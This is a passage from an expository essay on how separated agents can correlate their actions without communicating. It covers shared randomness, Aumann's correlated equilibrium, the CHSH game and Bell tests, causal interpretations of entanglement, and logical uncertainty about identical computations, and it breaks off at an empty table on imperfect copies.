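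Some real laws also conflict with Reichenbach's principle. In classical electromagnetism, the total charge inside a closed surface always matches the electric flux through that surface at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this would hold even at the first moment of the universe, if there was one, when no earlier event could have caused it. So the principle has exceptions, but it is a good guide to correlations between separate things with a history. Anyone who wants distant actions to match can use it by giving them a common cause.

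### Shared randomness as a resource

Separated agents can match their decisions by preparing a common cause in advance. One such cause is shared randomness, which means random bits that the agents received from one source before they were separated. Suppose two captains in different ports have to meet every night in either the northern or the southern harbour, while pirates try to guess which. If each captain tosses a coin, they meet only half of the time. If they always go north, they always meet, but the pirates soon learn where. If they take identical lists of coin tosses to sea and follow one line each night, they always meet without exchanging messages, and the pirates guess correctly only half of the time.

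But the list was fixed when the captains left. One night, the entry is north, and one captain can see from her port that the northern harbour is on fire. She can stay away, but the other captain will still go there. If both could see the fire, they could have agreed beforehand to go south whenever they saw one. Shared randomness lets them coordinate their responses to what both know, but neither can respond to what only the other has learned.

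Engineers face this problem when messages are too slow to be useful. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner (2026), in *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems*, study two routers that receive one customer each at the same moment and must immediately send them to one of two servers. Each router knows only how long its own customer's job will take. Sending the customers to different servers shortens the queue, but it also interrupts background work on both, and this work goes better in long unbroken stretches. If the jobs take times x₁ and x₂, the waiting time saved by splitting the pair is:

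w = c₁ × x₁ × x₂ + c₂ × (x₁ + x₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and c₁ is larger when the servers are busier. Because of the product x₁ × x₂, splitting helps most when both jobs are long. Whatever fraction of pairs the routers split, the best policy is to split those with w above some threshold.

No router can follow this policy alone, because w depends on both jobs. With a shared list of random bits, the routers can split 30 per cent of pairs on average, or any other fraction. But they can't pick out the pairs in which both jobs are long, because a router with a long job has to act the same way whether the other job is long or short.

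Random bits don't help in a purely cooperative task where nobody is trying to predict the players and there are no fixed proportions to keep to. Each possible list of bits amounts to a definite plan, and the average score over several plans can't be higher than the score of the best one. The bits help the captains because the pirates are trying to predict them, and the routers because they may need to split a set fraction of pairs. Random bits are also useful when the players' interests conflict.

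### A game of chicken

The economist Robert Aumann showed this in 1974. Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can yield or drive on, and neither can see what the other is doing. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob yields | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. This game, known as chicken, has three. In two of them, one player drives on and the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. If Bob yields with probability q, Alice expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from driving on. These are equal when q is 2/3, and by the same calculation Alice also yields with probability 2/3. Each then expects 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time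 in nine.

They can do better if a clerk draws one of three cards, A, B or C, with equal chances. The clerk tells Alice only whether the card is A, and tells Bob only whether it is C. Alice drives on if the card is A and otherwise yields. Bob drives on if it is C and otherwise yields. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review of Aumann's original paper, explain that he first used this arrangement in a slightly larger game with three actions for each player. It works in the same way here:

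| Card | Alice | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drives on | yields | 7, 2 |
| B | yields | yields | 6, 6 |
| C | yields | drives on | 2, 7 |

They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of (7 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 5. The clerk could just as well tell each of them what to do, since "not A" has the same effect on Alice as "yield".

Neither Alice nor Bob can gain by disobeying the clerk if the other obeys. If the clerk tells Alice to drive on, she knows that the card is A and that Bob will yield. She gets 7 by driving on and would get 6 by yielding. If the clerk tells her to yield, the card is equally likely to be B or C, so Bob yields with probability 1/2. She then expects (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5 from driving on. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

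The arrangement depends on the clerk telling each of them only part of the truth. If he announced card B to both, each would know that the other was about to yield and would drive on to get 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss to decide who goes first would avoid this problem, but it would give each only 4.5 on average. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria can give both players more than 14/3.

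People do not always follow such advice. In an experiment with a game of chicken that Forges and Ray describe, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich found that participants followed about 75 per cent of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium, and 53 per cent when it was not. Those who disobeyed good advice may have miscalculated the other player's probabilities or doubted that the other player would obey, but it is hard to tell.

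### Why disobeying changes nothing at the other end

Before the clerk speaks, the probability that Bob will yield is 2/3. It rises to 1 when Alice hears "drive on" and falls to 1/2 when she hears "yield". Alice acts on what she hears, so her action is also correlated with Bob's. Someone who watched the bridge for years would notice that Bob yielded whenever Alice drove on.

Suppose that Alice has seen these records, and the clerk has just told her to yield. She might reason that Bob has always yielded when she drove on, so if she drives on now, she will get 7. This is a mistake. In every recorded case, she drove on because the card was A. Today it is not A, and Bob is as likely to drive on as to yield. By disobeying, she would break the link between her action and the card, as she did when she threw away her slip on Mars and wrote a new one. The graph shows why:

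Alice's action ← what Alice hears ← card → what Bob hears → Bob's action

By the causal Markov condition, Alice's action is independent of Bob's given what she hears. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses this independence to calculate what a player should expect if she disobeys her recommendation. He keeps the probabilities she assigned on hearing the recommendation and changes only the payoffs.

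The same paper shows that the players don't need a clerk. Their actions form a correlated equilibrium if they start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, each then receives private information of any kind, and each always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. Aumann imagines two players who went to the same business school and a third who doesn't know what it teaches. The third player can expect the other two to act alike but can't guess what they will do.

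According to Aumann, each player in this result predicts the others' choices from the information that led to his own choice, and the choice itself adds nothing to that information. The result may seem paradoxical because each player's information includes what he himself is going to do, which makes it look as if he uses his own choice to predict the others', but Aumann calls this paradox illusory.

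If that is always so, then no prior arrangement can make it worthwhile to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's version of this game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. They could toss a coin to decide who should defect, and each would then expect 3. But the player assigned to cooperate knows that the other will defect, so he gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting too. Other arrangements also fail, because a player who holds his beliefs about the other fixed always gains by defecting. A correlation could favour cooperating only if a player's own choice gave him evidence about the other's choice beyond the information he already had, as may be true of two copies of the same agent.

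## Entangled particles: stronger correlation, still no signal

Two routers with a shared list of random bits can't pick out the pairs of customers that most need splitting, because each router has information only about its own job. Separated players can do better at some tasks of this kind if they share entangled particles, which have a joint quantum state. Their measurement results can match in ways that no list prepared beforehand could produce, but nobody can use the particles to send a message. A simple game shows both facts.

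### The CHSH game

Alice and Bob play as a team against a referee. They can agree on any plan beforehand but can't communicate once the game starts. The referee tosses a fair coin for each player to choose their question, 0 or 1, and each player replies with 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) presents this as its first example of a game in which entanglement helps. The game is called CHSH after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who discovered the inequality behind it.

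Suppose first that Alice and Bob have no particles and settle all their answers in advance. Call Alice's answers to the two questions a₀ and a₁, and Bob's b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they need all of the following:

| Alice's question | Bob's question | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a₀ = b₀ |
| 0 | 1 | a₀ = b₁ |
| 1 | 0 | a₁ = b₀ |
| 1 | 1 | a₁ ≠ b₁ |

If the first three rows hold, then a₁ equals b₀, which equals a₀, which equals b₁. So a₁ equals b₁, and the last row fails. Every plan loses on at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions, so no plan wins more than 75 per cent of the time. Always answering 0 wins exactly 75 per cent of the time.

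Shared random bits only let Alice and Bob switch between such plans from round to round, so even an unlimited supply makes no difference (Natur and Pereg, 2026, *Quantum Coordination and Nonlocal Games*). Private coin tosses don't help either, because Alice and Bob could have tossed the coins beforehand and made the results part of the plan.

### How entanglement beats 75 per cent

Alice and Bob now each receive one photon from an entangled pair. Each measures their photon's polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates, with a device that can be turned to any angle and shows either 0 or 1. For a suitable pair of photons, each result on its own is as random as a coin toss, but the two results agree with probability cos² d, where d is the angle between the devices. The results therefore always agree when the devices are at the same angle and never agree when they are at right angles.

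In the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, Alice turns her device to 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1. Bob uses 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. Each answers with whatever their own device shows.

| Questions (Alice, Bob) | Angles | Difference | Needed to win | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0°, 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| 0, 1 | 0°, −22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
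| 1, 0 | 45°, 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| 1, 1 | 45°, −22.5° | 67.5° | differ | 85.4% |

The exact probability is cos² 22.5°, or (2 + √2)/4. A theorem of Boris Tsirelson shows that no strategy using entanglement can do better.

Putting the four angles in order, −22.5°, 0°, 22.5° and 45°, shows why no plan could imitate this. Results at neighbouring angles disagree 14.6 per cent of the time. Suppose the photons left their source with a prepared answer for every angle. The answers for −22.5° and 45° could then differ only if the answer changed at one or more of the three steps between them, which would happen at most 3 × 14.6 per cent of the time, or about 44 per cent. Results at those two angles actually disagree 85.4 per cent of the time.

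Einstein had hoped for prepared answers of this kind. *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem* (2024) explains that the physicist John Bell called this the "genetic" interpretation, because it treats entangled particles like twins whose shared DNA makes them look alike. In 1964 Bell proved that this interpretation conflicts with the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Physicists usually report a sum called S instead of a percentage of wins. Let E(x,y) be the probability that the answers agree, minus the probability that they differ, when Alice's question is x and Bob's is y. Then:

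S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

The probability of winning is 1/2 + S/8, so the 75 per cent limit corresponds to S = 2 and the quantum limit to S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

"Stronger correlation" here means that the photons' results follow a pattern across all four pairs of questions that Alice and Bob can't match with a list. For any single pair, a list could match the photons or do better. The perfect clerk's two slips, for example, agree every time, and each provides 1 bit about the other. With the devices 22.5° apart, one photon's result provides only about 0.40 bits about the other's.

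### Why no message gets through

Bob's device might still seem to offer a way to learn Alice's question, since his result depends in some way on hers. Suppose that Bob's question is 1. The probabilities of each combination of answers are:

| Alice's answer, Bob's answer | Alice's question is 0 | Alice's question is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.427 | 0.073 |
| 1, 0 | 0.073 | 0.427 |
| 0, 1 | 0.073 | 0.427 |
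| 1, 1 | 0.427 | 0.073 |

The two columns are very different, but Bob can't see Alice's answers. To find how often he gets 0, we add the first two rows, and the total is 0.5 in both columns. He gets 1 the other half of the time. This is an example of the no-signalling condition:

Σₐ P(a,b | x,y) = Σₐ P(a,b | x′,y)

Here a and b are Alice's and Bob's answers, and x and x′ are any two questions for Alice. Summing over her answers gives the probability of Bob's answer, which is the same whichever question she gets. Likewise, the probability of Alice's answer does not depend on Bob's question.

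Alice can choose her angle but not her result. If she could force her photon to show 0 and keep the correlation, she could signal to Bob through her choice of angle. His result would be 0 with probability 0.854 if she chose 0°, and with probability 0.146 if she chose 45°. But she can only write down a 0 that the device didn't show, which breaks the correlation, just as writing a new slip on Mars does. Alice and Bob discover the pattern only when they bring their records together, which can't happen faster than light.

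Vijayadharan, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints*, checked the no-signalling condition with photons measured 49 metres apart. When one side's setting changed, the largest change they measured in the other side's probabilities was 0.0002, with an uncertainty of the same size. When they counted only the rounds in which both sides detected a photon, the change rose to 0.006, almost six standard deviations from zero. Detectors differ slightly in efficiency, so discarding rounds afterwards can create a dependence like this one, which neither side could have seen at the time or used to send a message.

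### Testing the prediction

Discarded rounds can also create false wins in the CHSH game. Every plan that wins on three pairs of questions loses on the fourth. If Bob stays silent whenever he gets his question from the losing pair, he and Alice win every round in which both answer. By varying the plan, they can still answer each question some of the time. Experiments that lose many photons are open to this objection, called the detection loophole. An experiment also has a locality loophole if its two sides are so close together, or answer so slowly, that information about one side's question could reach the other before it answers.

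Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in one experiment. They used one electron in each of two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart at Delft in the Netherlands. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cross that distance, and each laboratory chose its question at random and recorded its answer in less time than that. To avoid discarding rounds, the team made each electron emit a photon towards a third laboratory in between. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were entangled, and the team counted every trial that produced this pattern.

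Only a few announcements came each hour, so the team ran just 245 trials in 220 hours. They found S = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, and the answers met the winning condition in 196 trials, or 80 per cent. Even allowing for devices that remember earlier trials, the probability that prepared answers would do at least this well was at most 0.039, which by itself is modest evidence against prepared answers.

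Later tests made the case much stronger. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results* (2026) lists two more tests from 2015 and a fourth, with entangled atoms in Munich, from 2017. Other experiments focused on how the questions are chosen. According to *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026), one experiment chose them using light that left distant quasars more than 7 billion years ago, and found S = 2.65. In another, more than 100,000 people supplied the random bits for 12 laboratories on five continents. Vijayadharan and colleagues recorded about 1.9 million pairs of results and found S = 2.583, more than 265 standard deviations above 2, although they lost too many photons to close the detection loophole.

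If a detector's result becomes final later than physicists suppose, information from the other side might arrive in time to affect it. Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues (2026), in *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole*, report closing a weaker form of this loophole by varying only the distance between the stations. Hensen and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can exclude every conceivable alternative, because nobody can prove exactly when a random question or an answer arose.

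### Which part of common-cause explanation fails

To explain the answers by a common cause, we would look for some earlier state of affairs, usually written λ, that screens off one answer from the other:

P(a,b | x,y,λ) = P(a | x,λ) × P(b | y,λ)

λ can include anything in the shared past, however complicated, and it can leave the answers partly to chance. The equation also says that neither side's answer depends on the other side's question. If λ is independent of the questions too, the 75 per cent limit follows. Since experiments exceed it, at least one of these assumptions is false.

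If no influence travels faster than light and the questions are independent of λ, then screening off fails. Even a complete description of what left the source doesn't make the two answers independent. The source still matters, because unentangled photons can't exceed 75 per cent.

Once the pieces of the randomly broken brick are apart, each has a definite weight, and given those weights, Alice's scale reading adds no information about Bob's. Entangled photons have no such stage. If each photon had a definite answer for every angle by the time they were apart, those answers would be a plan, and plans can't win more than 75 per cent of the time.

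Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, explain why the quantum state itself can't be the common cause in an ordinary causal model. The experimenters prepare the same state in every round, and a variable that never changes can't make two others vary together. Similarly, if two actors ate identical food every night, the food wouldn't explain why they tended to be ill on the same nights.

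### Four causal readings

One response is to accept that some correlations have no cause, so Reichenbach's principle is false for entangled particles and we should stop looking for a mechanism. This avoids positing any exotic influence, and Wood and Spekkens think many who reject realism about quantum theory hold this view. However, the correlation changes in a precise way when we turn the devices, and disappears when we change the source. Anyone who says it has no cause must explain why it responds so reliably to these changes, and why we should still demand a common cause when two actors fall ill together.

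Others accept influences faster than light. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. The measurement that happens first influences the result of the other, however far away it is. But in relativity, spacelike separated measurements have no absolute order, so the theory has to add a preferred frame of reference to determine which came first, and no experiment reveals which frame that is. Wood and Spekkens also discuss a model with influences of large but finite speed by Jean-Daniel Bancal and colleagues, who showed that these hidden influences would allow people to send messages faster than light.

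Superdeterminism denies that the questions are independent of λ. If whatever prepared the photons also influenced which questions Alice and Bob would get, it could have given the photons a plan that wins on those questions, without any influence travelling faster than light. But experimenters have chosen the questions using quantum devices, light from quasars and key presses by thousands of people, and λ would have to influence them all in the right way. Medical trials also rely on the assumption that whatever assigns patients to treatments does not track how ill they are, and a superdeterminist has to explain why we can trust that kind of assumption in medical trials but not in these physics experiments.

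The remaining proposal is backward causation. In this account, Alice's choice of angle influences the state of the photons at the source, in the past, and that state influences Bob's result. The influence travels back in time along one photon's path and forward along the other's, so it never goes faster than light. *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling* (2025) lists the drawbacks: backward causation could create paradoxes in which an effect prevents its own cause, and we see no sign of it anywhere else.

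The readings disagree about what Alice's choice influences, which is why philosophers use bets on such results to test theories of rational choice.

### The fine-tuning argument

Faster-than-light influence, superdeterminism and backward causation share a further problem, because each prevents signalling only if its hidden probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that Alice's question reaches Bob's device. A hidden coin determines Alice's answer, and Bob's device gives the same answer unless both questions are 1, when it gives the opposite. This model wins every round. If the coin is fair, Bob sees 0 and 1 equally often, whatever Alice's question is. But if the coin favours 0 by 60 to 40 and Bob's question is 1, he gets 0 with probability 0.6 when Alice's question is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1. Over many rounds, he could learn her question from his own results.

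The influence exists in both versions, and only the exact fairness of the coin hides it. Wood and Spekkens call this fine-tuning. They argue that we should normally explain the independence of two variables by the absence of a causal connection, not by an influence that happens to cancel out. Programs that infer causes from data rely on the same principle.

They then show that no ordinary causal model can explain the results without fine-tuning:

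1. In the experiments, Alice's question is independent of Bob's question and of Bob's answer, and Bob's question is independent of Alice's answer.
2. Without fine-tuning, there is therefore no influence in either direction, and no common cause, between the members of any of these pairs.
3. An influence from Alice's answer to Bob's would correlate her question with his answer, so it would also need fine-tuning. The same goes for an influence from his answer to hers.
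4. What remains is a common cause of the two answers that is independent of the questions.
5. A common cause of this kind can't win more than 75 per cent of the time, and the experiments exceed 75 per cent.

The argument doesn't rule out hidden influences, because exact cancellation can have an explanation. Antony Valentini, a defender of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, compares the absence of signals to equilibrium in a gas. A gas spreads evenly through a room without anyone arranging its molecules, and hidden particle positions may likewise have settled into the one distribution in which the influence produces no signal. This makes the cancellation much less mysterious, but it also implies that matter slightly out of equilibrium could carry messages faster than light, so anyone who thinks such messages are impossible in principle can't accept it.

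Daley, Resch and Spekkens (2021), in *Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts of Bell inequality violations*, tested the objection about fine-tuning. They measured entangled photons with six settings on each side, fitted several causal models to one part of the data, and used them to predict another part. Classical models with faster-than-light influence or superdeterminism predicted worse than a model with only a common cause, in which quantum rules replace ordinary conditional probabilities. The classical models seem to have fitted chance departures from no-signalling in the first part that did not recur in the second.

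The test counts against models that leave the strength of the hidden influence open. It counts less against a theory like de Broglie and Bohm's, which in equilibrium makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics and so can't be adjusted to fit the noise. The quantum model also has a drawback, since we have to accept that a common cause need not screen off its effects in the ordinary sense.

Catani, van der Schaaf and Soares Barbosa (2026), in *Bell's go theorem*, propose a different change. They keep the ban on influences faster than light and the independence of the questions, but reject the idea that reality includes answers to measurements that nobody could perform together. Their common cause is a web of partial "records", each connecting only two of the four pairs of questions. So far, they have shown that such models can reproduce several quantum strategies, including the best one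 for the CHSH game. But they impose no-signalling and have not yet derived it. Other models in the same family win the game every time, so the authors still need to explain why the win rate in nature is limited to 85.4 per cent.

### Entanglement as a way to coordinate

Cryptographers use these correlations to produce secret keys, however we explain them. The two captains' list of coin tosses fails if the pirates copy it. But two people who beat the 75 per cent limit know that no list prepared in advance could have determined all their answers, as Natur and Pereg explain. This limits what an eavesdropper can know, even if she built their devices.

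Entanglement can also help two people meet. *Quantum Nonlocal Games on Graph Ensembles* (Tucker, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a referee puts Alice and Bob at random places on a ring of either three or six numbered sites, with equal probability. Each player sees only their own site's number. Both must then move one step, to the higher- or lower-numbered neighbour. They win if they end up at the same site or pass each other on the way.

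Without entanglement, the best plan is to move to the higher-numbered neighbour from site 4 and to the lower-numbered neighbour from every other site. This plan wins from 7 of the 9 pairs of starting places on the small ring and 14 of the 36 on the large ring. Its average win rate is 58.33 per cent, which shared random bits can't improve.

In the quantum version, each player holds one particle of an entangled pair. Each player's site number determines how they rotate their particle before measuring it, and the result determines which way they go. With the best strategy the team found, the players should meet 60.86 per cent of the time. The team tried it with two strontium ions in separate traps about 2 metres apart, and the players met 59.92 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.08 points. This beat the shared-randomness limit by about 1.6 percentage points, or 20 standard deviations.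 The rate was below the theoretical value because the entanglement was imperfect.

This is a small but clear improvement. The experiment measures how much entanglement helps players who follow the rules. Unlike in the Bell test at Delft, we have to trust that the traps didn't influence each other, since light crosses the 2 metres between them in about 7 nanoseconds.

Tucker and colleagues also calculated what happens if the players can see the numbers of the neighbouring sites, which sometimes reveals which ring they are on. The best classical plan still wins 58.33 per cent of the time, but a quantum strategy now reaches 62.5 per cent. As the team says, classical players could not match that result in this game, but coordination in general does not require entanglement. The two captains needed none to respond to a fire that both could see.

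Entanglement can help the two routers in a similar way. In the strategy Ferreira da Silva and Wehner analyse, each router chooses a measurement angle based on the length of its own job and sends the customer to the server the result indicates. For some fractions of split pairs, the routers are better at choosing which pairs to split than any shared list would allow, so customers wait less and the background work does not suffer. These results come from mathematics and simulation. They compare entanglement only with routers that don't communicate at all, so we don't yet know whether it would beat routers that exchange slightly outdated messages.

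If only one captain can see a fire, entanglement would not let her warn the other. Likewise, in the meeting game, Alice's choice of measurement changes how often her move fits with Bob's, but it has no effect on how often Bob goes each way.

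## Distant copies of the same computation

Anyone can make two distant machines match by giving them the same problem, which is easier than producing entangled particles and keeping them entangled. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose Alice has visited both planets and inspected each calculator transistor by transistor. She knows that both work and that somebody has entered the same two numbers into each, but she hasn't done the multiplication herself. Both calculators will display their answers at noon, and they are too far apart for light from one display to reach the other in time to affect its answer.

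Alice doesn't know what number either display will show, but she is sure that both will show the same one. When she sees 56,088 on the Mars display, she knows at once that the Venus display shows it too. For her, the two displays are correlated, although neither influences the other. If she smashed the calculator on Mars, the one on Venus would still show 56,088.

With the envelopes, Alice didn't know the outcome of a past event, the coin toss. Here she has every physical fact that bears on the displays and lacks only a result of arithmetic. Only something that the coin toss had influenced could reveal what was on Bob's slip, but anyone with a pencil can work out what the Venus calculator will show, even someone who has never had any contact with either machine.

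### A missing point in the graph

Suppose a reliable friend tells Alice that the answer is either 56,088 or 56,808. Both are about the right size and both end in 8, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. An ordinary causal graph of the situation looks like this:

Mars display ← Mars calculator ← factory → Venus calculator → Venus display

The factory explains why the calculators are alike. But Alice has inspected both, so she knows the direct causes of both displays. By the causal Markov condition, one display should then give her no further information about the other, and she should multiply their probabilities:

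| Mars display | Venus display | Probability from the graph | Alice's actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,088 | 56,088 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 56,808 | 56,808 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 56,088 | 56,808 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 56,808 | 56,088 | 0.25 | 0 |

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses bets to show that nobody would act on the graph's probabilities. In this version, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune multiply 678 by 987, and the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and just as happily pay $1 for one that pays $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669,168. If the displays were independent, a ticket that pays $100 if both calculators show those numbers would be worth $25, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. You would gladly pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one of them does, because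 it is certain to pay, but if the displays were independent it would be worth only about $1.58.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a point, here called R, for the unknown result of the multiplication:

Mars display ← R → Venus display

Each display now depends on R as well as on its own calculator. Alice gives each possible value of R a probability of 1/2. Given either value, both displays are certain, so the graph now yields the probabilities in the last column of the table. If she learns R another way, such as by doing the sum on paper, the displays become independent. She may still wonder whether radiation has damaged one of the circuits, but she would learn nothing about the other calculator by finding out.

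### Correlated for whom?

Yudkowsky argues that we can give probabilities to possible answers to 123 × 456, even though the answer is fixed at 56,088. A die roll written down in a sealed envelope is just as fixed, he says, and we have to make choices when we don't know such things. In one of his examples, you must choose between being shot if 678 × 987 is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who can't work out the product in time would choose the first gamble, and so treats the probability that the product is 669,186 as less than 15/16.

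Alice has logical uncertainty about the answer: she is uncertain about the result of a fully specified computation because she has not carried it out. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her own beliefs would have no such uncertainty. After inspecting the calculators, such a reasoner would assign probability 1 to each display showing 56,088, and probability 1 to both showing it. The joint probability would equal the product of the individual probabilities, so the displays would be independent for her, and her graph would not need R. The correlation exists only for reasoners with limited time or computing power.

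The standard rules of probability describe a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The axioms of arithmetic entail that 123 × 456 is 56,088, and a statement can't be less probable than one that entails it, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the product. *Logical Induction* (2016), which presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, traces this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Approximating the unlimited reasoner may not help because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, an approximation might assign sensible probabilities to a computation's result only after running the computation.

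There are nonetheless better and worse ways to be uncertain about mathematics. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test that uses the first digits of an endless sequence of numbers that quickly become too large to calculate. In many such sequences, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. If there is no quick way to tell which ones do, a good reasoner's probability that the next number begins with 1 should settle at about 0.30. The paper's algorithm passes this test. Although each number's first digit is fixed, 0.30 is a better probability than 0.11, which treats all nine digits alike.

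Whether the displays are correlated therefore depends on what we mean by probability. If we mean a reasonable degree of belief, they are correlated for Alice, who learns 1 bit about one display from the other, but not for anyone who has already done the calculation. If we mean physical chance, they are not correlated, because a working calculator has practically no chance of showing anything except 56,088, and any tiny chances of failure are independent.

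Probability can also mean how often something happens over many trials. If the calculators do the same calculation every day, the displays never vary, so they can't be correlated. If somebody on Earth radios a new pair of numbers to both planets each day, the displays vary together. But those numbers are an ordinary common cause, and they screen off the displays from each other. On days when the numbers are 123 and 456, both displays always show 56,088.

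The calculators are therefore no exception to Reichenbach's principle, though entangled photons are on some readings. The photons' correlation appears in recorded frequencies, and reasoning could not remove it. Identical programs can do no more than a shared list that nobody has read yet, so they would not help Alice and Bob win the CHSH game more than 75 per cent of the time. But two captains could replace their long list of coin tosses with a short program that generates a harbour for each night. They would always meet, and the pirates could predict where only if they obtained the program and had time to run it.

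### Is the answer a cause?

R behaves much like a common cause. It screens off the displays from each other, and it seems to explain them. It is natural to say that both calculators show 56,088 because that is what 123 × 456 equals. But Yudkowsky warns against taking the graph to mean that a number physically acts on the world. He says only that our uncertainty about computations is "causelike", because it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about causes.

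R is not a cause by the test of intervention. Someone could have turned the clerk's coin over, but no one could change the product of 123 and 456. If we keyed different numbers into both calculators, they would do a different calculation. R also has no time or place, so it can't be an earlier event that influenced both displays. As Wood and Spekkens argued about the quantum state, something that never varies can't make two other things vary together, and the only thing that varies here is which answer Alice thinks possible.

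We can still ask what would happen if R were different. On the graph, setting R to another value changes both displays, and timeless decision theory uses this operation to work out what an agent should do. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that we have no good model of supposing something mathematically impossible. Suppose that 123 × 456 were 56,089. Subtracting the true product from both sides gives 0 = 1, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that both displays are blank. Mathematicians accept this kind of inference in proofs by contradiction. If we reject the inference, we remain certain of the axioms while supposing something they rule out, and our beliefs no longer obey the rules of probability.

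In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present a theory of rational choice that grew out of timeless decision theory. They admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they regard this as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

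However, no one knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true. Alice likewise doesn't know the answer, so she can ask what the Venus display will show if it is 56,808. She is reasoning from evidence, as we do when we predict a storm from a barometer, and R works well for this. It doesn't follow that R also works when we set it to a value we know to be wrong. Abram Demski, a supporter of functional decision theory, comes close to conceding this in a comment on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He says that logical induction has so far yielded only a kind of evidential conditional, which concerns what to expect on learning something, and not the counterfactuals that the theory needs.

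### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. "Subjunctive" refers to sentences about what would be so. For example, if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336, every working calculator that did this sum would show a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about whether functions exist as objects. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the idea in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

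Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator causally and subjunctively. This stretches their definition, because the scribe copies the answer without doing the addition herself.

They contrast subjunctive dependence with coincidence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Choosing a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the calculator in Tokyo. The envelopes are a better contrast, because the two slips are correlated, but through the coin toss rather than a shared function.

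The same idea applies to agents if we treat a decision procedure as a function from an agent's beliefs and wants to its actions. Two agents who use the same procedure and start with the same beliefs and wants are related in the same way as the two calculators. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy. Like Alice before noon, the agent may know while she is still deciding that she and her copy will do the same thing, without yet knowing what it will be.

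### Imperfect copies

Real agents are never perfect copies, so it matters how quickly the correlation fades as they become less alike. They differ partly because they face different situations. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, which is an algorithm with all its inputs specified. Two agents running the same algorithm are certain to get the same result only if their inputs are also the same.

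But different inputs don't necessarily destroy the correlation. If somebody on Venus keys in 123 × 457, the displays will differ, but Alice can add 123 to the Mars result and predict that the Venus display will show 56,211. Some differences in input also don't affect the output. Two copies of an agent in rooms of different colours will still choose alike if their procedure ignores colour. The correlation disappears if the inputs differ in ways that affect the output and we can't tell how the procedure responds to them.

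Copies can also make mistakes. Suppose that two copies face the same yes-or-no decision and that their procedure, correctly followed, gives one answer. Each copy independently gives the other answer with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

An observer who initially thinks that the procedure is equally likely to say yes or no can learn the following amounts about one copy from the other:

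| Probability of error, e | Probability of agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
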